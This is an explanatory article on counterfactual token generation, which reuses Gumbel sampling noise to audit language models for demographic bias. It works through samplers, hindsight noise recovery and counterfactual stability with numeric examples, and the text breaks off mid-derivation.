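# Counterfactual token generation for auditing bias in large language models

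## What does it mean to rerun a language model with the same random draw?

Counterfactual token generation is a method for working out how a language model's reply would have read if a detail in the preceding text had been different. The model writes the reply again with that detail changed, using the same random numbers as before. Researchers introduced the method in 2024, and one of its first uses was to look for bias. An auditor changes the sex or race in a description of a person, reruns the model, and attributes any change in the reply to that detail, because the random numbers were the same both times. How far that attribution holds depends on how the model turns random numbers into words, which is the subject of much of the debate about the method.

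### How a model produces a reply

A large language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and the full set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A second procedure, the sampler, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it picks "all". The program adds "all" to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text (in which "the" has a probability of 0.77), and the sampler picks again. This repeats until the sampler picks a special token that ends the reply.

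In principle, the sampler is the only source of randomness. But computers are deterministic, so the sampler gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a function whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a simple method in which the generator supplies a number between 0 and 1. The sampler lays the token probabilities end to end along that interval and returns the token the number lands on. In the textbook example, 0.30 would give "all" and 0.50 would give "the". Other samplers follow different rules, but they all need random numbers, and these numbers are the sampling noise. The model, the prompt and the noise together determine the reply.

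Users can also adjust the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. As it approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most likely token, and at zero the sampler always picks that token.

Auditing a model at temperature 0 may not remove chance, because hosted models can still vary there, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with clinical cases. Three of the four locally served models stopped contradicting themselves at temperature 0, but a hosted model did not. A more basic problem is that each temperature gives different distributions and so, as Beckers notes, effectively a different model. If a hospital runs its system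 at 0.7, an audit at 0 does not test the model the hospital is effectively using.

### The attribute swap and the problem of chance

The attribute swap is the usual way to test a model for bias. The tester changes a demographic detail in a text, leaves the rest the same, and compares the replies. Economists used this design before language models existed. They sent employers otherwise identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names, and the White-sounding names received more call-backs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied the design to medicine by giving 17 models descriptions of patients in pain that differed only in the patient's identity. Some descriptions stated the identity outright ("a 38-year-old Black woman") and others implied it with a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Emily Walsh.

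A first name can signal both sex and race and may carry associations of its own, so auditors need to choose carefully what to swap. The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-department triage, changes both the stated gender and the first name. Separate conditions change only one of them. One turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", while another keeps the gender and replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name in the audit's name lists. If changing only the name changes the answer, the model is reacting to something about the particular name, which an auditor who had only compared Keisha with a White man would have missed. Young and Matthews used at least two names per group for the same reason.

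Even with careful wording, though, chance can still change a model's output. In a pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a clinical agent (a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient) identical text twice, describing a patient with signs of heart damage. The agent recommended intensive care the first time but not the second. If the second version had changed the patient's race, an auditor could easily have recorded the difference as bias.

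Bellibatlu and colleagues also found variation between identical runs. They ran sixteen synthetic cases ten times each, changing nothing, and compared the runs in pairs. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs overall, with rates of 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution over controlled substances. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Attribute-swap audits usually report the flip rate, which is the share of paired replies in which the outcome changes after the swap. A flip rate of 10% would be well above the variation between identical runs for the most consistent of these models, but well below it for the least consistent.

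Running each version many times averages out chance, so the auditor learns whether the model recommends a strong opioid less often for one group than for another. That is enough for many purposes, but it does not settle what happened in a single case. If a model recommends the opioid half the time regardless of who the patient is, two separate runs will disagree half the time even though there is no bias. Now suppose the rates are 60% for White patients and 50% for Black patients. Repeated runs will reveal the gap, but when the model does not recommend the opioid for a particular Black patient, they cannot show whether a White patient would have got the same answer on that occasion.

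### The favourite-colour example

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate their answer to this question with a toy example in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Someone asks a model for its favourite colour, and the model names blue and adds a remark about the sea. They then ask what the rest of the reply would have been if the model had picked purple. This example changes a word in the reply, whereas an audit would often change the prompt, but the logic is the same because the model computes each new token from all the text before it.

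| Colour in the text | Noise for the rest of the reply | Rest of the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | Original | "It is the color of the sea." |
| Blue | Fresh | "Thanks for asking. Do you also like it?" |
| Purple | Fresh | "Thanks for asking. What is your favorite?" |
| Purple | Same as the original | "It is the color of lavender." |

The second row shows that the model does much the same with fresh noise when the colour is still blue, so the chattiness came from the new noise. Someone who saw only the original and the purple reply with fresh noise would wrongly conclude that purple had made the model turn chatty and drop its remark about the sea. With purple and the original noise, the sentence keeps its shape and lavender replaces the sea, a change that is related to the colour.

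The reply the model actually produced is the factual reply. Rerunning the model with the same noise gives the counterfactual reply. Rerunning it with new noise is independent resampling, which Chatzi and colleagues call interventional generation.

Setting the same seed twice is not enough to get the last row in this example, because the two runs start from inputs of different lengths, as Chatzi and colleagues mention in a footnote. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the model uses five draws to generate "My favorite color is blue" in the original run and a sixth for the full stop. In the rerun, those five words, with purple in place of blue, are already part of the input, so the model generates the full stop first. A generator restarted from the same seed gives the full stop its first draw instead of its sixth, and every later token also gets a draw from five places too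 early. The fix is to record the generator's state at each token and resume from the matching point.

A shared seed can be enough when no part of the reply moves into the input. If the auditor changes only the prompt and the model writes the whole reply, the first random draw picks the first token of the reply in both runs, however long the prompts are, provided the software draws random numbers only when it picks a token. Young and Matthews paired their replies this way, although two of their models ran on services that did not apply a seed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared seed to compare different models on the same prompt. Two identical copies of a model can get different test scores by chance, and using the same random draws for both removes that difference.

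### Why the counterfactual needs the noise

The theory behind this comes from the study of causation, in particular the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its main tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and an independent noise term. For a language model, in the version of Chatzi and colleagues, three equations describe step *i* of a reply:

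- *Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁)*: the network *f_D* computes the next-token distribution *Dᵢ* from the text so far, *Sᵢ₋₁*.
- *Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)*: the sampler *f_T* picks the token *Tᵢ* from that distribution, using the noise *Uᵢ*.
- *Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∘ Tᵢ*: the program adds the token to the end of the text.

After the prompt, the only source of randomness is *Uᵢ*, and the text doesn't affect it, so "the same noise with a different name" has a definite meaning. The auditor can change the name in the prompt, keep every *Uᵢ* the same, and compute the new reply step by step.

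Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association concerns patterns in observed data, such as whether Black patients get fewer opioid recommendations in a hospital's stored replies. Any difference might be due to other differences between the patients' cases. Intervention means changing something and observing what follows, as in an attribute-swap audit with fresh noise. This shows how the model tends to respond when the auditor sets the patient's race, but each new reply is generated independently of earlier ones. Counterfactuals concern how a particular event would have turned out if something had been different. For example, given the reply this patient got, what would the reply have been with a different race in the prompt?

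Answering a counterfactual question requires establishing what the noise was, making the change, and recomputing the reply with the same noise. Without the first step, it becomes a second-level question about the effect of an intervention. The sampler must also be specified, because two samplers can assign the same probabilities and still give different replies when the prompt changes. Both 2024 papers on language models use the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. When the prompt changes but the noise doesn't, this sampler tends to keep the original token unless another token has become more likely relative to it.

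Beckers rejects the premise, arguing that if each draw is truly random, the original reply carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced. A fresh run on the changed prompt then already gives a counterfactual, meaning a reply the model might have given. On this view, reusing the noise favors replies close to the original, which helps for some purposes but hinders others, such as searching for small edits that change the answer a lot. The dispute is more about which procedure should be called counterfactual than about what either one computes. An auditor who wants to know what the model might say to such a patient can use fresh runs. Answering the patient's question about that one occasion requires reusing the original noise and making an assumption about the sampler.

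### Where the method came from

Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced the Gumbel-max causal model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to check medical treatment policies that a computer had learned from patient records before anyone used them. They simulated sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and recorded 1,000 simulated patients treated under a good policy. They then trained a second policy on those records with blood glucose and diabetes hidden. The second policy was worse, as they expected, but standard evaluation methods rated it above the first.

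They then estimated what would have happened to each patient under the second policy, with the chance events inferred from that patient's own record. On average, these estimates were just as misleading as those from the standard methods, but individual cases revealed a problem that the average had not. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the second policy. A close look at one of these records showed that the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because glucose was not among the variables it had learned from.

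Two groups independently applied the idea to language models at about the same time. Chatzi and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, published in September 2024. They keep the model fixed, change the text, and reuse the noise from the original run. They wanted to let a model produce alternatives to its own past output, and they demonstrated the method on bias detection by swapping sex and race in descriptions of fictional people.

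In November 2024, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues published *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. They change the model and ask how a given sentence would have come out of the altered version. Researchers often edit a model to correct one fact or remove one tendency, and want to know whether the edit affects anything else. One edit in the paper moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Ravfogel and colleagues had the original model continue 500 openings from Wikipedia, most of them probably unrelated to the Louvre, and regenerated the continuations with the edited model. The Louvre edit and a similar one about koalas were the most precise they tested, but the edit distance between the original and regenerated texts was still 10 to 15%.

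The two papers also get their noise differently. Chatzi and colleagues reuse the noise the sampler drew, so there is a single counterfactual reply. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished sentence and draw noise values that could have produced it, a technique known as hindsight sampling. Many sets of values fit the same sentence, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals. An auditor can do the exact rerun on an old reply if the random number generator's states were saved. If only the text survives, the auditor has to use hindsight sampling, which requires the model's probabilities.

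## How is the reply to a changed prompt generated from the same noise?

Chatzi and colleagues generate the reply to the changed prompt with the Gumbel-max sampler, reusing the saved states of the random number generator so that the noise is the same. An example with a single word shows how this works and why the same swap changes some replies but not others.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

In the Gumbel-max sampler, the noise *Uᵢ* at step *i* is a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. Given the next-token distribution *Dᵢ*, the rule for picking the token *Tᵢ* is:

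*Tᵢ = the token t with the largest value of log Dᵢ(t) + Uᵢ(t)*

The numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that a draw is at or below *x* is exp(−e⁻ˣ). About nine draws in ten fall between −1 and 3. A computer can generate a draw from a uniform random number *V* between 0 and 1 by calculating −log(−log *V*).

Suppose a model is about to write a person's job and only three words are possible. When the person's name is Anna, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.5, "engineer" 0.3 and "teacher" 0.2. When the auditor changes the name to Adam, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows the sums for two different sets of noise.

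| Noise for nurse, engineer, teacher | Name | Nurse | Engineer | Teacher | Word picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | Anna | −0.49 | −0.80 | −0.61 | nurse |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | Adam | −1.00 | −0.29 | −0.61 | engineer |
| 1.5, 0.1, 0.3 | Anna | 0.81 | −1.10 | −1.31 | nurse |
| 1.5, 0.1, 0.3 | Adam | 0.30 | −0.59 | −1.31 | nurse |

The swap lowers the sum for "nurse" by 0.51 and raises the sum for "engineer" by 0.51 whatever the noise, so "engineer" gains 1.02 on "nurse". With noise of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, "nurse" was only 0.31 ahead of "engineer" before the swap, so it loses its lead. With noise of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.3, it was 1.91 ahead and stays ahead. Both original replies contain "nurse", so a reader could not tell from them that its lead was small in one case.

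### Why the noise leaves the probabilities intact

Adding noise would be no use in an audit if it changed how often the model picks each word. It doesn't, and Ravfogel and colleagues include the standard proof. Write *pₜ* for the probability of token *t*. The chance that its sum is at or below *x* is exp(−*pₜ*e⁻ˣ), so the density of the sum at *x* is *pₜ*e⁻ˣ exp(−*pₜ*e⁻ˣ). For the sampler to pick *t* with a sum of *x*, every other token *s* must have a sum below *x*, which has probability exp(−*pₛ*e⁻ˣ). The draws are independent, so these terms multiply. The probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1, so the exponents combine and the product simplifies to

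*pₜ × e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ)*

The part after *pₜ* is the density of the standard Gumbel distribution, which integrates to 1 over all values of *x*. The sampler therefore picks token *t* with probability *pₜ*, exactly as the model specifies.

Taken on its own, each reply in a pair is therefore an ordinary sample from the model for its own prompt. Sharing the noise affects only how the two replies relate to each other. Statisticians call this kind of pairing a coupling. The proof also works if the sampler adds the noise to the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. Logits differ from log-probabilities by the same constant for every token, so the ranking does not change.

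### The same sampler in common software

Programs that run language models often use an equivalent procedure without explicitly drawing Gumbel noise. They draw an exponential random number *E* for each token, divide the token's probability *p* by *E*, and pick the token with the largest result. The chance that *E* is above *x* is e⁻ˣ. The chance that −log *E* is at or below *x* is the chance that *E* is at least e⁻ˣ, which is exp(−e⁻ˣ), so −log *E* is Gumbel noise. Taking logarithms does not change which number is largest, and log(*p*/*E*) equals log *p* − log *E*, so both procedures pick the same token.

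In the example, Gumbel noise of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 corresponds to exponential numbers of 0.82, 0.67 and 0.37. Dividing Anna's probabilities by these numbers gives 0.61, 0.45 and 0.54, so "nurse" has the largest value. Dividing Adam's probabilities by the same numbers gives 0.37, 0.75 and 0.54, so "engineer" has the largest value.

The sampler works as if each word had an alarm clock set to ring after a time of *E*/*p*, where *E* is a random number and *p* is the word's probability. It picks the word whose clock rings first. For the same *E*, doubling a word's probability halves the time until its clock rings. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities, and therefore the ringing times, but keeps the same random numbers.

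Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, describes this rule in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and measures what happens when different prompts share noise. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the same 500 multiple-choice questions in each of 100 passes. When all the questions in a pass had the same seed, the proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied from pass to pass 11.8 times as much as they would have by chance, compared with 1.03 times when every answer had its own seed. If the noise happened to favour "B" at the step where the model gives its answer, it favoured "B" in every question answered at that step.

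An auditor wants the two replies in a pair to share the same noise, but wants the noise to be independent between pairs. If every patient in a test set gets the same seed, the same noise affects every case, and a thousand patients provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases would. It is better to give each patient a new seed and use it for both versions of that patient's description.

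The source code in vLLM's *topk topp sampler* shows that the sampler can also depend on the settings and the hardware. On Nvidia chips, requests with their own seed get the exponential rule, while unseeded requests that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens may go to the FlashInfer library. On CPUs, vLLM adds Gumbel noise directly and generates it differently, so the same seed may not give the same noise as on an Nvidia chip. On one type of AMD chip, unseeded requests without a token restriction share one set of exponential numbers if vLLM processes them together, so replies that an auditor assumes are independent could have the same noise.

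SGLang, another open-source program, has a seeded sampler that uses a hash function to compute Gumbel noise from the seed, then adds the noise to the logits. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers added this sampler because the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the library SGLang is built on, can give different results depending on which other requests are being handled at the same time.

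### Regenerating the reply, step by step

The algorithm of Chatzi and colleagues takes the original reply, the saved generator states, and the swap, which consists of a position *i* and the text that should stand there instead. It then works through the reply in order:

1. Before step *i*, copy the original tokens.
2. At step *i*, put in the changed text.
3. At each later step *j*, restore the generator to the state it had at step *j* of the original run and regenerate the noise *Uⱼ*. Run the model on the changed text so far to get a new distribution, pick the token with the largest log-probability plus noise, and add it to the text.
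4. Stop when the model produces the token that ends a reply, or at the maximum length.

When the auditor changes the prompt, *i* is 0, so there is nothing to copy and the model generates the whole reply again, reusing the same noise from the first step onward. This suits a system that receives details of real people, such as a triage tool, because the auditor changes only the user's input.

A swap inside the output overrides a token the model generated. Suppose the user asked for a description of a new employee and the model wrote "Anna works as a nurse." The auditor replaces "Anna" at step 1 with "Adam", and the model regenerates everything from step 2 onwards. The noise that originally led to "Anna" is no longer needed. The model will probably generate "works as a" again, but those words could change.

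The auditor can also fix more of the text by entering "Adam works as a" at step 4, so that the model regenerates only the job and what follows. This isolates the effect of the name on the job, with the words in between unchanged. Chatzi and colleagues use both versions to study sex and income, letting a fictional person's other details change along with their sex in one version and keeping everything else before the income the same in the other.

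The changed text at step *i* can be any length. If the new name takes two tokens and the old one took one, the model still generates the next token with the noise from step *i* + 1.

Saving the generator's states avoids storing the noise itself. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 500 tokens require 50 million random numbers, or about 200 megabytes at four bytes each. Chatzi and colleagues report that a generator's state in PyTorch is only 16 integers, which makes 8,000 integers for the same reply. Restoring a state reproduces all 100,000 numbers for that step. The rerun takes about as much computation as generating an ordinary reply, since the model still has to compute a distribution for each new token.

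An auditor can check the setup by running the algorithm on the unchanged prompt, which should return the original reply word for word. If it doesn't, the noise or the model's probabilities differed between the runs, and the auditor can't attribute a change in the reply after a real swap to the attribute alone.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

Most systems adjust the distribution before they sample from it. To apply a temperature *τ*, vLLM divides the logits by *τ*. The Gumbel-max sampler then picks the token with the largest (log *D*)/*τ* + *U*, which is also the token with the largest log *D* + *τU*. Lowering the temperature therefore has the same effect as scaling down the noise.

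Temperature can change the result of a swap even when the random numbers are identical. After the change from Anna to Adam, "engineer" is 0.51 ahead of "nurse" in log-probability. If the noise is 1.5 for "nurse" and 0.1 for "engineer", it favours "nurse" by 1.4, which keeps "nurse" in front at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.3, that advantage shrinks to 0.42, so the word changes to "engineer". An auditor who reruns a reply should therefore use the temperature of the original run.

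Systems also commonly exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold *p*. Both are easy to add to the scheme, because the sampler just picks the token with the largest sum among those that remain. In vLLM, the seeded sampler still draws a number for each excluded token, so each token keeps the same noise when the exclusions change.

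But with either filter, as Chatzi and colleagues point out, the sampler no longer guarantees counterfactual stability, the rule that another token can replace the chosen one only if its probability rose relative to the chosen token's. Take Anna's probabilities again, with *k* = 2, so the sampler can pick only "nurse" or "engineer". If the noise is 0.6 for "nurse", 1.5 for "engineer" and 0.1 for "teacher", it picks "engineer". Suppose a different swap changes the probabilities to 0.32 for "nurse", 0.30 for "engineer" and 0.38 for "teacher". "Engineer" is now in third place, so the filter removes it. Of the two words left, "nurse" has the larger sum, so the reply changes from "engineer" to "nurse", even though "nurse" has become less likely relative to "engineer". Without the filter, the word would have stayed "engineer".

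Whether this breaks the rule depends on which probabilities one uses. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the filter as part of the model's computation. On that view, the probability of "engineer" fell to zero and the rule still holds. Either way, a tiny shift in probability can push a word past the cut-off and change the reply, so it helps the auditor to check whether the original word was still available after the swap before drawing strong conclusions from a change.

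Chatzi and colleagues tested two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Even without the guarantee, replies regenerated with the original noise stayed closer to the original text than replies generated with fresh noise, under both top-k and top-p sampling.

### Recovering noise that nobody recorded

When only the text of a reply survives, hindsight sampling draws one of the many sets of noise that could have produced it, with the correct probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues do this for each token in the text in three steps:

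1. Draw the largest sum, which belongs to the token that actually appears in the text. When the calculation uses log-probabilities, this sum follows the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a sum for every other token from that token's own Gumbel distribution, truncated so that the value falls below the largest sum.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its sum. The remainder is the noise.

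This works because the terms separated in the earlier proof, which means that the largest sum has the same distribution whichever token it belongs to. The auditor can therefore draw that sum without knowing anything else about the noise. The auditor then knows from the text only that all the other sums were lower.

The alarm clock analogy leads to the same result. When the clock for "nurse" rings first, each remaining clock still has a full random wait ahead of it, because exponential waiting times have no memory. If the largest sum is *m*, the truncated draw for another token with probability *p* is therefore −log(e⁻ᵐ − log(*V*)/*p*), where *V* is again a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

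Suppose the only record is that the model wrote "nurse" for Anna. The table shows three sets of noise that hindsight sampling might recover, and the word each one gives for Adam.

| Sums drawn for nurse, engineer, teacher | Recovered noise | Sums after the swap | Word for Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10, −0.50, −1.00 | 0.79, 0.70, 0.61 | −0.41, 0.01, −1.00 | engineer |
| 1.00, −0.60, −0.90 | 1.69, 0.60, 0.71 | 0.49, −0.09, −0.90 | nurse |
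| −0.40, −1.60, −0.70 | 0.29, −0.40, 0.91 | −0.91, −1.09, −0.70 | teacher |

All three sets of noise give "nurse" for Anna, but each gives a different word for Adam. "Teacher" is possible even though its probability did not change, because "nurse" became less likely. The auditor can repeat the recovery many times and report how often each word comes up. More repetitions make those proportions more precise but cannot show which word the original noise would have given, because the text does not contain that information.

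The same method works for longer texts. The auditor runs the model over the finished reply to get the model's scores at every step, recovers the noise for each token separately, and then generates the counterfactual reply as before. If the new reply is longer than the original, the extra steps use fresh noise, since the original reply has no tokens at those steps from which to recover it.

Besides the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, the method needs the original prompt, temperature and filters. If any of these is wrong, the recovered noise will still reproduce the text under the wrong settings, so the auditor will get no warning.

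Ravfogel and colleagues applied the procedure to 75 sentences in which a model had placed the Louvre in Paris. They recovered the noise and used it to regenerate the sentences with the model they had edited to place the museum in Rome. Of the new sentences, 54.6% mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Several repeated the original opening exactly, changed the city, and then gave different details. One original dated the Louvre's foundation to 1308 and credited Bernard le Gendre, and its counterpart gave 1108 and Pope Hadrian.

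### The Gumbel Machine

Hindsight sampling can also be applied to a person's writing, as though a model had produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses this to help students, who may find it hard to learn from an exemplary answer that looks nothing like their own work. The system rewrites a student's text to earn a different score on one criterion, such as organisation or wording, while keeping it close to the original.

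The system recovers noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates a new version with the recovered noise. Its recovery procedure differs from that of Ravfogel and colleagues. It first draws noise for the student's word that is large enough to lift that word above the highest logit of any token, then draws noise for the other words that keeps them below the student's word. This avoids a sum over the whole vocabulary and always reproduces the text, but the noise does not follow the correct distribution. In the Anna example, the exact method gives "nurse" negative noise about one time in seven, while this version never does. The error may not matter for writing feedback, but it would bias an estimate of how often a swap changes a reply.

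McNichols and colleagues also multiply the recovered noise by a number, *β*, to control how closely the new text follows the old. Their main tests use a *β* of 0.1 or 0.05, which, by the same algebra as for temperature, is equivalent to reusing the noise at that temperature. With the noise scaled down this much, the model might not reproduce the student's text even from the same prompt, so the result is more a controlled rewrite than a strict counterfactual.

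They tested the system on 4,689 summaries by school pupils and 2,279 essays by university students learning English. Beforehand, they trained the model on student writing and then on pairs of texts with different scores, so that it learned what writing at each score looks like. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance between the old and new texts. Score agreement measures how well the score another language model gives the new text matches the target, with 1 as a perfect match.

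| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: score agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: score agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt asking for minimal edits | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Prompt with examples of each score | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.264 |
| Prompt to identify and replace passages | 0.498 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Trained model without recovered noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
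| Gumbel Machine (trained model with recovered noise) | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

On the summaries, the system has much better score agreement than the prompts, but the last two rows show that this improvement comes from the training. Adding the recovered noise made the summaries somewhat more similar to the originals, with almost no loss of score agreement. On the essays, it doubled the similarity but reduced score agreement by a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger commercial model, had a score agreement of 0.604 on the summaries and 0.484 on the essays when its prompt included examples of each score. The smaller trained model did better than this on the summaries but worse on the essays.

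Four people with experience of teaching English each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the Gumbel Machine and one from the prompt asking for minimal edits. They judged the two equally similar to the student's text in 97 of the 200 comparisons. In the rest, they judged the Gumbel Machine's version more similar 62% of the time. There was no significant difference overall in how useful they found the versions for teaching.

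In a test relevant to hindsight sampling, McNichols and colleagues applied the recovered noise at full strength to an untrained model, with and without the student's text in the prompt. The new version's similarity to the original was 0.612 with the text and 0.331 without it, so the noise alone did not keep the two close. The researchers suggest that an untrained model assigns low probability to student writing, and that the recovered noise then mostly reflects the mismatch between the model and the writer. They describe their results as counterfactuals for a stand-in model, because students plan and revise their work rather than sampling one token at a time. An auditor who recovers noise from a model's own reply, using the original prompt and settings, avoids this mismatch.

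## Why Gumbel noise, and what would another sampler have answered?

The Gumbel-max sampler is one of many procedures that pick each token with the probability the model assigns it. These procedures can still produce different tokens when the auditor changes the input and reruns the model. Suppose the model wrote "nurse" for Anna, and the word changes when the auditor changes the name to Adam. One sampler always changes it to "engineer", another always changes it to "teacher", and Gumbel-max sometimes picks "engineer" and sometimes "teacher".

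### Inverse transform sampling

The simplest alternative is inverse transform sampling, the method Beckers describes. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, and one random number picks the token whose segment it falls in. The order of the tokens doesn't affect how often each is picked, because the length of a token's segment is always its probability.

Anna's probabilities were 0.5 for "nurse", 0.3 for "engineer" and 0.2 for "teacher", and Adam's were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows which numbers give which word under two orders.

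| Order | Anna | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nurse, engineer, teacher | nurse 0–0.5, engineer 0.5–0.8, teacher 0.8–1 | nurse 0–0.3, engineer 0.3–0.8, teacher 0.8–1 |
| nurse, teacher, engineer | nurse 0–0.5, teacher 0.5–0.7, engineer 0.7–1 | nurse 0–0.3, teacher 0.3–0.5, engineer 0.5–1 |

A number between 0.3 and 0.5 gives "nurse" for Anna but not for Adam. These nurses all become engineers under the first order and teachers under the second. With Gumbel-max, five in six become engineers and the rest become teachers.

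An auditor cannot tell from the replies which answer is right. If the auditor runs each prompt a million times, "nurse" will appear in about half of Anna's replies and 30% of Adam's under all three samplers. The samplers differ only in how they pair Adam's replies with Anna's, and ordinary replies don't reveal that pairing. In causal inference, such a counterfactual is called non-identifiable, because several mechanisms fit all the data but give different answers.

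### The four-state example

Oberst and Sontag demonstrated the problem with a patient who can end up in one of four states. Changing the treatment changes the probabilities as follows.

| State | Original treatment | Other treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the patient had the original treatment and ended up in state 2. Under inverse transform sampling with the states in numerical order, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. With the other treatment, state 2 covers the interval from 0 to 0.25 and state 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the patient would have ended up in state 3. If we swap states 3 and 4 in the order, the patient would have ended up in state 4 with the same random number.

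State 3 is a strange answer because the other treatment makes that state less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, so there seems to be no reason for a patient to move from state 2 to state 3. Oberst and Sontag wanted a rule that excludes such answers.

### Counterfactual stability

Their rule, counterfactual stability, compares how much each probability changed in proportion to its original value. Write *p* for the probabilities before the swap and *q* for those after it. If the sampler originally picked token *i*, then the counterfactual token cannot be a different token *j* whenever

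*qᵢ / pᵢ ≥ qⱼ / pⱼ*

In the patient example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the rule excludes a move from state 2 to state 3 but allows a move to state 4. Under Gumbel-max, the patient stays in state 2 with 77% probability and otherwise moves to state 4.

It takes only a few lines to show that Gumbel-max always follows the rule. If the sampler picked *i*, its sum was larger than that of *j*:

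*log pᵢ + Uᵢ > log pⱼ + Uⱼ*

The swap adds log(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*) to the sum for *i* and log(*qⱼ*/*pⱼ*) to the sum for *j*, while the noise stays the same. If the ratio for *i* is at least as large as the ratio for *j*, then *i* gains at least as much as *j* and stays ahead. So if the token with the largest ratio was chosen before the swap, it is chosen after it too. In the job example that token is "engineer", so if the model wrote "engineer" for Anna, it also writes "engineer" for Adam.

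When there are only two possible tokens, stability alone determines how often the answer would change. Suppose a model is asked whether to give a patient a strong opioid, and says yes for 60% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Under stability, changing a patient from Black to White can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. The share of "no" answers falls from 50% to 40%, so one in five of the Black patients who were refused the drug would have received it had they been White. Without stability, the same two rates are consistent with any proportion from one in five to all of them.

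With three or more tokens, samplers can follow the rule and still give different answers. The ratios in the job example are 0.6 for "nurse", 1 for "teacher" and 1.67 for "engineer", so "nurse" can become "teacher" or "engineer", and "teacher" can become "engineer". Nothing can become "nurse", so the 30% of Adam's replies that say "nurse" must all come from the 50% of Anna's that do. Every stable sampler therefore keeps the word in 60% of the replies where Anna was a nurse, but the rule does not determine what the other 40% become. For this swap, both orders of inverse transform sampling follow the rule, and they give opposite answers.

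Researchers usually have to assume stability because they cannot test it. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) covers an exception, predicting what a second expert would have said about a case that only one expert judged. If the experts do not talk to each other, the second opinion is the same whether or not the first expert also gave one, so researchers can collect both opinions on some cases and compare them with the model's predictions. On 20,426 judgements of 1,560 images, a Gumbel-max model in which similar experts share noise predicted second opinions better than a non-causal model. No similar check exists for the treatment example, because a patient cannot receive two treatments on the same occasion.

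### How often the token stays the same

The choice of sampler also affects how many replies change, and therefore the flip rate. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2025) gives an exact formula for the probability that the token stays the same under Gumbel-max. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) had already given the same expression for each token.

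The alarm clock version of the sampler makes the formula easy to derive. Each token *i* has an exponential random number *Eᵢ*, and its clock rings at *Eᵢ*/*pᵢ* before the swap and *Eᵢ*/*qᵢ* after it. The sampler picks token *j* both times if its clock rings first both times. This happens when every other token *i* satisfies

*Eᵢ > Eⱼ × max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)*

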